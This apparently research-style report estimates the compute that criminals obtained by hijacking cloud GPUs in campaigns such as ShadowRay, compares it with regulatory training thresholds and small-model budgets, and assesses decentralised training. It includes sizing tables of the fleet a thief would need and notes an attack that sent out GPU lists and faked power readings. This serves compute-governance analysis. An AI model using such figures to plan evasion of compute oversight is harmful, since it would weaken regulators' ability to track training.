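The total spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published before selling shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs by converting FLOP into GPU-hours and multiplying by a rental price. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated total for final runs, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

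These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would differ. Experiments lose time to failed jobs and waits between runs, so each dollar spent on them yields fewer useful FLOP. Final runs probably account for more than a tenth of OpenAI's research FLOP even if they took only a tenth of the money.

The same problem affects reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 10%, a given number of FLOP takes four times as many GPU-hours as at 40%. The H100-hours in the table of models above are therefore probably too low for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

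A model's final training run is only part of the compute used to develop it. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, since OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $115 million at the cheapest H100 rental price, just over 1% of that quarterly spending.

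Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public track how developers divide their compute. That would help to establish how much compute a newcomer could save by copying what already works. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

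## How do the hijacked fleets compare with frontier training runs?

By the central estimates, every known campaign gave its attackers less than a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The upper bounds are much higher, and two exceed the threshold. The first ShadowRay campaign could have supplied at most about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 2024 Ukrainian case at most about 1.6 × 10^25. Both upper bounds are based on sums of money, because nobody has published a GPU count for either case.

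### Every campaign in one table

The table converts each total to H100-hours and then to FLOP, at 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP per H100-hour. The last column compares that FLOP figure with Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Where there is too little evidence for a central estimate, the table gives only an upper bound. Parks and Ho committed fraud rather than hijacking accounts, but their cases give a sense of scale.

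| Campaign | Estimate | Basis | H100-hours | FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ShadowRay | Low | Observed clusters, assumed GPUs and time | 21,000 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| First ShadowRay | Central | Observed clusters, assumed GPUs and time | 310,000 | 4.5 × 10^23 | 4.5% | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| First ShadowRay | Ceiling | Inferred from money | 48 million | 6.9 × 10^25 | 690% | 69% | 14% |
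| ShadowRay 2.0 | Low | Mostly assumed | 1,700 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.0005% |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Central | Money and assumptions | 130,000 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.04% |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Ceiling | Money and assumptions | 6.3 million | 9.0 × 10^24 | 90% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Ukraine, January 2024 | Low | Assumes no GPUs | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ukraine, January 2024 | Central | Earnings and Parks's ratio | 630,000 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.18% |
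| Ukraine, January 2024 | Ceiling | Earnings and Sysdig's ratio | 11 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | 160% | 16% | 3.2% |
| PoeLLM | Low | Observed servers, assumed to have no GPUs | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| PoeLLM | Central | Observed servers, assumed GPUs | 97,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| PoeLLM | Ceiling | Observed servers, one A100 assumed in each | 4.5 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 64% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
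| Smominru | Ceiling | Observed machines, CPUs only | 1.2 million | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Ukraine, June 2025 | Ceiling | Police estimate of losses | 470,000 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 6.8% | 0.7% | 0.14% |
| Parks (fraud) | Ceiling | Unpaid bills | 360,000 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Ho (fraud) | Ceiling | Unpaid bills | 225,000 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 2020 supercomputers | Ceiling | Known hardware, assumed full use | 180,000 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
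| Microsoft's customers, 2023 report | Ceiling | Bills | 31,000 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 0.45% | 0.05% | 0.009% |

The 64,000 Bitcoin miners at Luxor add nothing to the total because they can't train a model. The ceilings add up to about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so a single group would have needed every fleet in the table, from 2017 to 2026, each at its largest conceivable size, to reach California's threshold. The four central estimates above zero add up to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the European threshold.

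The fleets look bigger when compared with the lower limits listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^23 FLOP if the data was mainly biological sequences. All four of those central estimates exceed that threshold. A 2025 proposal for an international agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. None of the central estimates reaches that limit, but five of the ceilings do.

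### Three conversions to FLOP

Lumelsky and Elbaz valued the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster at up to $4 million a year. If all of that was for A100s at $3.50 an hour, and the attackers held the cluster for a full year, then:

$4 million ÷ $3.50 per GPU-hour ≈ 1.14 million A100-hours

1.14 million A100-hours × 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per hour ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP and a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Calculating from the fleet's speed gives the same answer, since 130 A100s running at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second for a year (31.5 million seconds) do 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

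For the first ShadowRay campaign, Oligo's "almost a billion USD" gave a ceiling of 9,300 H100s held for seven months, or 48 million H100-hours:

48 million H100-hours × 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

As a check, 9,300 H100s deliver 3.7 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second. Over seven months, or about 18.4 million seconds, that comes to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which differs only by rounding.

In the Ukrainian case, Sysdig's ratio put the cost of the suspect's computing at $106 million, enough for 35 million A100-hours at $3 an hour:

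35 million A100-hours × 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per hour ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At $4 an hour, the result is 1.2 × 10^25.

### What researchers saw and what the totals add

Only one theft of GPU time has been measured exactly. An intruder ran eight A100s in a single AWS account for five minutes, which comes to 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 33 million of 10^25 FLOP.

In the larger cases, investigators mostly counted things other than GPUs. Oligo Security saw hundreds of hijacked clusters in the first ShadowRay campaign and published the GPU model in one machine. In the second campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw a thousand-node cluster with its processors at full load and a cluster of A100s, but they didn't count the A100s. They also report "significant GPU utilization" on several clusters but give no figures. Police in the Ukrainian case counted accounts and virtual servers, and Black Lotus Labs counted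 servers infected with PoeLLM.

Everything else in the main table is inferred or assumed, including the number of GPUs in each cluster or server and how long the attackers held them.

### The case for 10^25

The first ShadowRay campaign is the most likely to have reached 10^25. Oligo's researchers looked inside the clusters and wrote that most nodes had GPUs. Most of the GPU models were, they wrote, out of stock and hard to get, which suggests that the clusters contained more than cheap or obsolete cards. Some of the clusters gave attackers access to accounts at Lambda Labs, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs. Oligo based its valuation on a few weeks of observation, so the valuation may leave out clusters that the attackers had already lost.

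The claim doesn't depend on the billion dollars either. The central estimate assumes 300 clusters with eight A6000s each, held for five weeks. Suppose instead that each cluster had 32 A100s and that the attackers held them for 14 weeks:

300 clusters × 32 A100s × 2,352 hours ≈ 22.6 million A100-hours ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

None of those numbers is implausible. A cluster of 32 A100s is four ordinary GPU servers. A fleet of 9,600 would have rented for $250 million to $340 million a year, well within Oligo's valuation. If the mining had run for fourteen weeks, it would have started in December 2023, three months after the earliest reverse shell that Oligo found.

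At its ceiling, the campaign would have done more than three times the computation used to train GPT-4. It would also have exceeded the computation used for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, another of the largest models of the time, which Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling is about equal to the Epoch AI estimate for GPT-5 that Rahman cites, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In the data behind Epoch AI's projection of model counts, the first model above 10^26 FLOP is Grok 3, from February 2025. On the most generous reading, then, a criminal group had enough computing power in early 2024, for a few months, to do a training run as large as any known up to then.

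Either of two further assumptions would take the campaign past 10^26 FLOP. If Oligo's billion dollars were seven months' rent rather than a year's, which is the less likely reading, the total would be 82 million H100-hours, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training in 8 bits would double the ceiling to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but only if the GPUs were H100s. The only models Oligo identifies on hijacked clusters in its two posts are the A6000 and the A100, neither of which has an 8-bit floating-point mode.

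The Ukrainian case looks strong instead because of the reported number of servers. Constantinescu (2024), in *Cryptojacking Mastermind Accused of Illegally Mining Over $2 Million Arrested in Ukraine*, repeats the authorities' figure of a million virtual servers. If each had a single A100, together they would have needed only 22 hours to perform 10^25 FLOP.

### How far the totals fall

Each ceiling assumes that every machine had powerful GPUs and ran for the whole campaign. The next table changes one assumption at a time for the four campaigns whose ceilings are above half of 10^25. The A6000 column replaces the chips with A6000s and keeps the number of GPU-hours the same.

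| Campaign | Ceiling (FLOP) | All A6000s | GPUs in a tenth of machines | One month of control | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ShadowRay | 6.9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Ukraine, January 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Unchanged | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
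| PoeLLM | 6.4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^22 |

Any one of the changes brings the first ShadowRay campaign down to roughly 10^25, and any two bring it below 2 × 10^24. The evidence supports two of them fairly well. The only hardware listing that Oligo published shows A6000s, and the first miner it noticed dates from five weeks before its post. The third change lowers the estimate more than the evidence supports, because Oligo said that most nodes had GPUs. Assuming A6000s may also lower it too much if the billion dollars was an accurate rental value, because the same money would have rented more of the cheaper cards.

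The Ukrainian total doesn't depend on how long the suspect controlled the servers, since $106 million pays for the same number of GPU-hours in one month as over two years. It depends on the ratio of cost to earnings. To reach 10^25 at $3 an hour, he would have needed $67 million of A100 time, or 33 times what he earned. Parks used about $3.50 of computing time for every $1 he earned. At that ratio, the Ukrainian total falls to about 10^24, even if every server had a GPU. If the suspect mined on ordinary processors, it falls almost to zero.

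In ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers also set their software to take only 60% of a cluster's processors and GPUs, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz. That limit alone would cut the ceiling from 9.0 × 10^24 to 5.4 × 10^24.

### The unknown that matters most

The comparison depends most on the number and type of GPUs in the hijacked machines. For the first ShadowRay campaign, the central estimate is the equivalent of 1.25 H100s in each of 300 clusters, and the upper limit is 31 per cluster. These figures differ by a factor of 25, while the estimates of time differ by a factor of six. In the Ukrainian case, the hijacked machines may have had no useful computing power at all, depending on their GPUs.

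Attackers may hold a machine for hours or for months. If they replace each machine they lose, the fleet stays the same size, so short stays on individual machines don't necessarily mean a small total amount of computing. The fleet still provides no GPU computing if none of its machines has a GPU.

Some criminals probably have better counts of hijacked GPUs than researchers. The Hacker News reports that in the SANSAR attack of October 2026, the attackers sent a list of the victim's GPUs to an outside server. They also replaced temperature and power readings with random values, so the owner's monitoring records would be of little use for estimating how hard the chips had worked. If police seized a server holding such lists from a large campaign, they could replace most of the assumptions about hardware with a count.

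### The fleet a thief would need

The fleet needed for each threshold depends on how long the thief can keep it.

| Target | Time | H100s | A100s | A6000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 30 days | 9,600 | 31,000 | 62,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 90 days | 3,200 | 10,300 | 20,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 365 days | 790 | 2,500 | 5,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30 days | 96,000 | 309,000 | 617,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 103,000 | 206,000 |
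| 10^26 FLOP | 365 days | 7,900 | 25,400 | 51,000 |

These are averages over the whole period, so a thief who kept losing machines would have to keep replacing them. A year is also longer than a developer would normally choose. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources.

The eight A100s from the AWS intrusion would take more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster, generously assumed to have 130 A100s, would take about 20 years. The 2,400 A6000s in the central estimate for the first campaign would take just over two years. The 112,000 A100s that thieves could in theory have requested on AWS in November 2025 would take about eight days.

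To perform 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, a thief would need almost as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold over the next two years. Some single data centres now hold as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, so a break-in at one of them could exceed every campaign in the main table. The entire JUPITER supercomputer at Jülich would take about 12 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

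The fleet sizes are calculated as if the stolen machines worked together as well as chips in one data centre. In Rahman's simulation of 34 small sites joined by ordinary internet connections, only 37% of the compute remains useful. At that efficiency, the fleets would need to be 2.7 times as large.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of hijacked computing power in FLOP. The nearest comparison is Rahman's estimate for a developer that buys chips and hides them from regulators. Such a developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years using 32 H100s at two sites, which is more than the central estimate for any hijacking. The hardware would cost $1.6 million, less than the $2 million the Ukrainian suspect earned.

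## What capable models have been trained with far less compute?

DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as leading commercial models when it came out in December 2024, and it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the European threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^23. Two of the central fleet estimates exceed gpt-oss-20b's total, but none reaches DeepSeek-V3's. A fleet with a tiny fraction of Grok 4's training compute could have had enough raw FLOP to train a useful model, if its machines could have worked together.

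### A ladder of published budgets

Developers who let anyone download their models often publish what the training took. Most of these models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small share of the parameters. The formula based on parameters and tokens then counts only these "active" parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

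6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek (2024) reports using 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The FLOP and GPU-hours together imply that the chips ran at about 33% of their 16-bit peak.

GPQA Diamond is a convenient measure of ability. It is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1%, a strong result in 2024, but models trained with far less compute have since matched it.

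OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the larger model's training at 2.1 million H100-hours and the smaller one's at "almost 10x fewer", or a little over 210,000. At 40% utilisation, these figures convert to 3.0 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger total is probably too high. The 120b model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 98 trillion tokens to use that much compute, several times what comparable developers report. OpenAI's utilisation may have been well below 40%, or reinforcement learning may have taken up much of the time.

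The smaller gpt-oss model scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, 12 points above DeepSeek-V3, with less than a tenth of the GPU-hours for training. Part of that lead comes from the extra computing it uses to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. At its lowest reasoning setting, it scores 56.8%, slightly below DeepSeek-V3. It also scores lower than DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 85.3% against 88.5%.

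Trinity Large is one of two American models from 2026 with well-documented budgets. Arcee AI, a company of about 30 people, trained it on 2,048 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. VentureBeat reports that the run took 33 days, which is about 1.6 million GPU-hours. The model has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the same estimate. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports a GPQA Diamond score of 63.3% for a preliminary version. The team had spent most of its cluster time on pretraining and did only light post-training.

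The other is Beam, which Reflection AI announced in October 2026. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining took under four weeks on 6,144 GB300s, or at most 4.1 million GPU-hours. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

Reflection AI then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, using another 7.1 million GPU-hours. A GB300's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.5 times an H100's. At the 5% to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, this stage would have added between 3 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Beam's total training compute could therefore exceed the European threshold, although pretraining used only a third of that amount.

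| Model | Release | Hardware | GPU-hours | Training FLOP | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | H100s | 210,000 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 71.5% |
| Trinity Large (preview) | Early 2026 | 2,048 B300s | 1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 63.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | H100s | 2.1 million | 3.0 × 10^24 (probably less) | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59.1% |
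| Beam | October 2026 | 6,144 GB300s, then 10,500 | Up to 4.1 million, then 7.1 million | 0.65–1.6 × 10^25 | 90.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, Beam scored 72.4% on GPQA Diamond. That is 13 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which used about the same pretraining compute, although Reflection AI had also given Beam an extra stage of training on subjects such as science and code.

GPQA Diamond understates the gap between Beam and the best models because the top scores are now bunched near the maximum. Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese open model, scores 93.5%, three points more than Beam. The gap is wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, where Kimi K3 scores 46.9%, Beam 36.0% and gpt-oss-120b 14.9%.

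EngGPT2, a European model from March 2026, used the least compute of the models in this section. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours, nearly all on A100s, at a cost of €500,000. The total is 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, based on a measured utilisation of 21% in pretraining.

### Where the hijacked fleets would land

This table compares the central fleet estimates with the ladder in raw FLOP.

| Campaign | Central estimate (FLOP) | Highest rung reached | Share of DeepSeek-V3 |
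|---|---|---|---|
| PoeLLM | 1.4 × 10^23 | EngGPT2 | 4% |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | 1.9 × 10^23 | EngGPT2 | 6% |
| First ShadowRay | 4.5 × 10^23 | gpt-oss-20b | 14% |
| Ukraine, January 2024 | 9.0 × 10^23 | gpt-oss-20b | 27% |

All four fleets together would reach Trinity Large's training compute but only about half of DeepSeek-V3's. The Ukrainian fleet's ranking is the least certain, since nobody has shown that it had any GPUs.

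These placements are generous because the fleet estimates assume 40% utilisation, and most of these developers achieved less. Arcee's figures imply about 10% of the B300's 16-bit peak, and Reflection AI reports 21% for Beam's pretraining. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million H200-hours and 15 trillion tokens for Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, which implies about 29% utilisation.

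Comparing GPU-hours avoids the problem. The central estimate for PoeLLM was 310,000 A100-hours, only a quarter more than EngGPT2 took, although in FLOP it looks 2.5 times as large. The Ukrainian fleet appears to have two-thirds of the FLOP needed for Trinity Large. But Arcee used 1.6 million B300-hours to train that model, equivalent to about 4 million H100-hours at peak speed, and the central estimate for the fleet is 630,000.

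The first ShadowRay attackers would also have had to use the training methods of early 2024. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 38 downloadable models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by that spring, 86% of them with less than 10^24. The central estimate of the attackers' compute, 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, was thus typical of a large downloadable model at the time. The biggest of the 38, Falcon-180B, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the later gpt-oss-20b is far more capable and took less than a tenth as much compute.

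### How training efficiency moves the ladder

Better algorithms, data and post-training let a fleet of a given size train a more capable model each year, if its operator knows the new methods.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the best-known estimate. Using data on 231 language models, it found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains ranging from fivefold to less than twofold. The estimate measures performance by how well a model predicts text, so it excludes gains from post-training. The data ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

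Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead measured ability on tests. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then related that score to training compute:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the amount that capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability, the compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of:

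e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, because the yearly gain is fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k. The full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

To see how much this matters, take Mistral Large, a French model released in February 2024. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which can be rounded to 10^25. By December 2026, 2.8 years had passed:

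At threefold a year: 10^25 ÷ 3^2.8 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 320,000 H100-hours

At sixfold a year: 10^25 ÷ 6^2.8 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 46,000 H100-hours

The threefold result almost equals the central estimate for the first ShadowRay campaign. At the sixfold rate, every fleet in the table above would have enough FLOP to match Mistral Large with today's methods.

Other estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both of the studies above, gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the least training compute needed to reach a given ability falls, which is the most relevant measure for someone with little compute. It finds a 16-fold to 60-fold fall a year for 2023 to 2025. However,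 sixtyfold gains for 2.8 years would mean that about 70 H100-hours were now enough to match Mistral Large. No model on the ladder comes anywhere near that, so the highest rates can't have applied for the whole period.

In one very fast improvement on the ladder, the training compute used to reach a GPQA Diamond score of about 60% fell elevenfold in just over seven months, from DeepSeek-V3 to gpt-oss-20b. That is equivalent to about fiftyfold a year. But this compares only two models on one test, and it spans the one-time switch to reasoning models.

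A small run may also gain less than these rates suggest. Ho discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements grow with scale like this, some of the measured progress came from developers building bigger models, and a group with only 10^23 FLOP would get less of it. For runs of about 10^23 FLOP, the experiments imply a 2.2-fold yearly gain from algorithms alone. Matching Mistral Large would then take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than any of the central fleet estimates. But that calculation leaves out better data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress.

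Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A hijacked fleet of constant size therefore shrinks relative to the largest training runs, even as the models it could train get better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also predicts that efficiency gains will increase the amount of compute that needs monitoring, which is the problem backslashN raised.

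### What published budgets leave out

A published budget usually covers only the run that worked. DeepSeek's total excludes its earlier research and its small experiments on design and data. Arcee's 33 days for Trinity Large exclude the first few attempts, in which the model stopped spreading its work evenly across its experts and the training stalled. Sirovatka and colleagues tried several fixes, then made six changes at once because they had no time to test each separately.

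*It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models entirely on synthetic data, is unusual because it counts the compute used for development. The project used 16,044 H100-hours, of which 6,145 went into producing the final dataset. If the first ShadowRay attackers had used the same share of their 310,000 H100-hours for development, they would have had about 119,000 left for the final run, not enough to train gpt-oss-20b.

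Preparing data also takes a lot of work that isn't counted in the GPU-hours. For Beam, Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. Its staff then built separate filters for mathematics, code and science, because standard filters would have discarded at least 80% of the technical text they wanted to keep. Public datasets would save a newcomer some of this work.

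Staff skill is harder to measure. Arcee was small, but it worked with two specialist companies, Prime Intellect on the training and DatologyAI on the data. VentureBeat reports that the Trinity Large run cost $20 million, or about $12 per GPU-hour. That is high even for B300s, so the total probably includes salaries, data and other work.

Some models trained with little compute also depend on the compute already used to train other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning this way from DeepSeek's R1 series, and its post-training took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours. Arcee used instructions written by stronger models, and the GPU-hours in *It's All Training* exclude the project's use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their efficiency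 estimate because of this dependence on other models' compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the original's training compute.

Adapting a downloaded model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 H200-hours for such a project, not counting tests and discarded runs.

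## Could scattered hijacked GPUs train one model together?

Mining suits hijacked machines because each guess is independent of the others. Ten thousand scattered GPUs mine ten thousand times as fast as one, and if half of them disappear overnight, the rest keep mining. Training one model is much harder to spread out because the machines have to exchange very large updates, hold the model in memory and stay available long enough to be useful. These constraints would probably limit a scattered hijacked fleet to about a tenth of the training its raw FLOP would otherwise allow, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from a half to a fiftieth.

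### Why the FLOP don't simply add up

The simplest way to train on many machines is data parallelism. Each machine, or each tightly connected group of machines, keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It uses that text to calculate a gradient, a list of how much to adjust each parameter. The machines then average their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy and move on to the next batch. None can continue until the average arrives, so one slow connection delays all of them.

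Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second. The model has 671 billion parameters, each gradient value takes 32 bits, and the data has to travel both out and back:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

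14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per update ≈ 235,000 updates

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Many hijacked servers are in data centres and have much faster connections than a home. At 10 gigabits per second, the same exchange would still take about 32 years. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that the largest model an internet connection of that speed could synchronise in under a second has 560 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

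Memory is another limit. In a common set-up, training uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the running averages that guide each adjustment. DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 130 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. An A6000 has 48 gigabytes, so it could train a model of at most about 3 billion parameters by itself.

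Developers can work around the memory limit with pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the machine with the next layers. This lets small GPUs help train a large model, but the pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage. If every machine holding one stage goes offline, training stops.

### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces communication by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges, up to 500 in the original experiments. The sites then average the changes each copy has made since the shared starting point and apply the result to the shared model. Every site starts the next round from the updated model.

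Synchronising every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the time would fall from 5,000 years to about ten years at 60 megabits per second, and from 32 years to about 23 days at 10 gigabits per second. Sending each value in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut both figures by another factor of eight.

But averaging several separately trained copies gives a slightly worse model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. Loss falls so slowly as training grows that making up even these small differences takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI equates the penalty at eight nodes to a 1.5-fold reduction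 in training compute.

It then extrapolates to 10,000 nodes, which amounts to multiplying by 1.5 for every eightfold increase:

1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

A group with 10,000 separate nodes would therefore need about six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to train an equally good model. This is a very long extrapolation, since Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies of a model. The penalty shrank as the models grew, and with two copies the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than under ordinary training. The sixfold figure could be too high for large models, or too low if a new problem appears beyond a few dozen nodes.

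Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil called frontier training across ordinary computers "almost impossible" because the internet is too slow and unreliable. But Epoch AI's December 2025 article concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger runs, and that gathering enough chips is the harder problem.

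### What willing participants have achieved

Decentralised training, in which machines in many places train one model over ordinary internet connections, has produced several models. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It ran on up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for about eight, so they were training about 82% of the time.

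Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is much larger. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Their method combines DiLoCo's infrequent synchronisation with heavy compression. Each site sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 parameter changes, in 2 bits each, and saves the rest to add to later updates. This cuts the data sent in each exchange by a factor of 146. Synchronising took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the sites computed 94.5% of the time.

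That total is slightly above the raw central estimate for the first ShadowRay campaign, 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The two fleets also had similar combined speeds. Covenant-72B had an average of 16.9 contributing sites, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, or about 300 H100-equivalents in total. The central estimate for ShadowRay is 2,400 A6000s, or 375 H100-equivalents. But those A6000s were spread across some 300 clusters, about eight per cluster, and a Covenant site had far more memory and speed than eight A6000s. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that a Covenant site rents for about $50 an hour.

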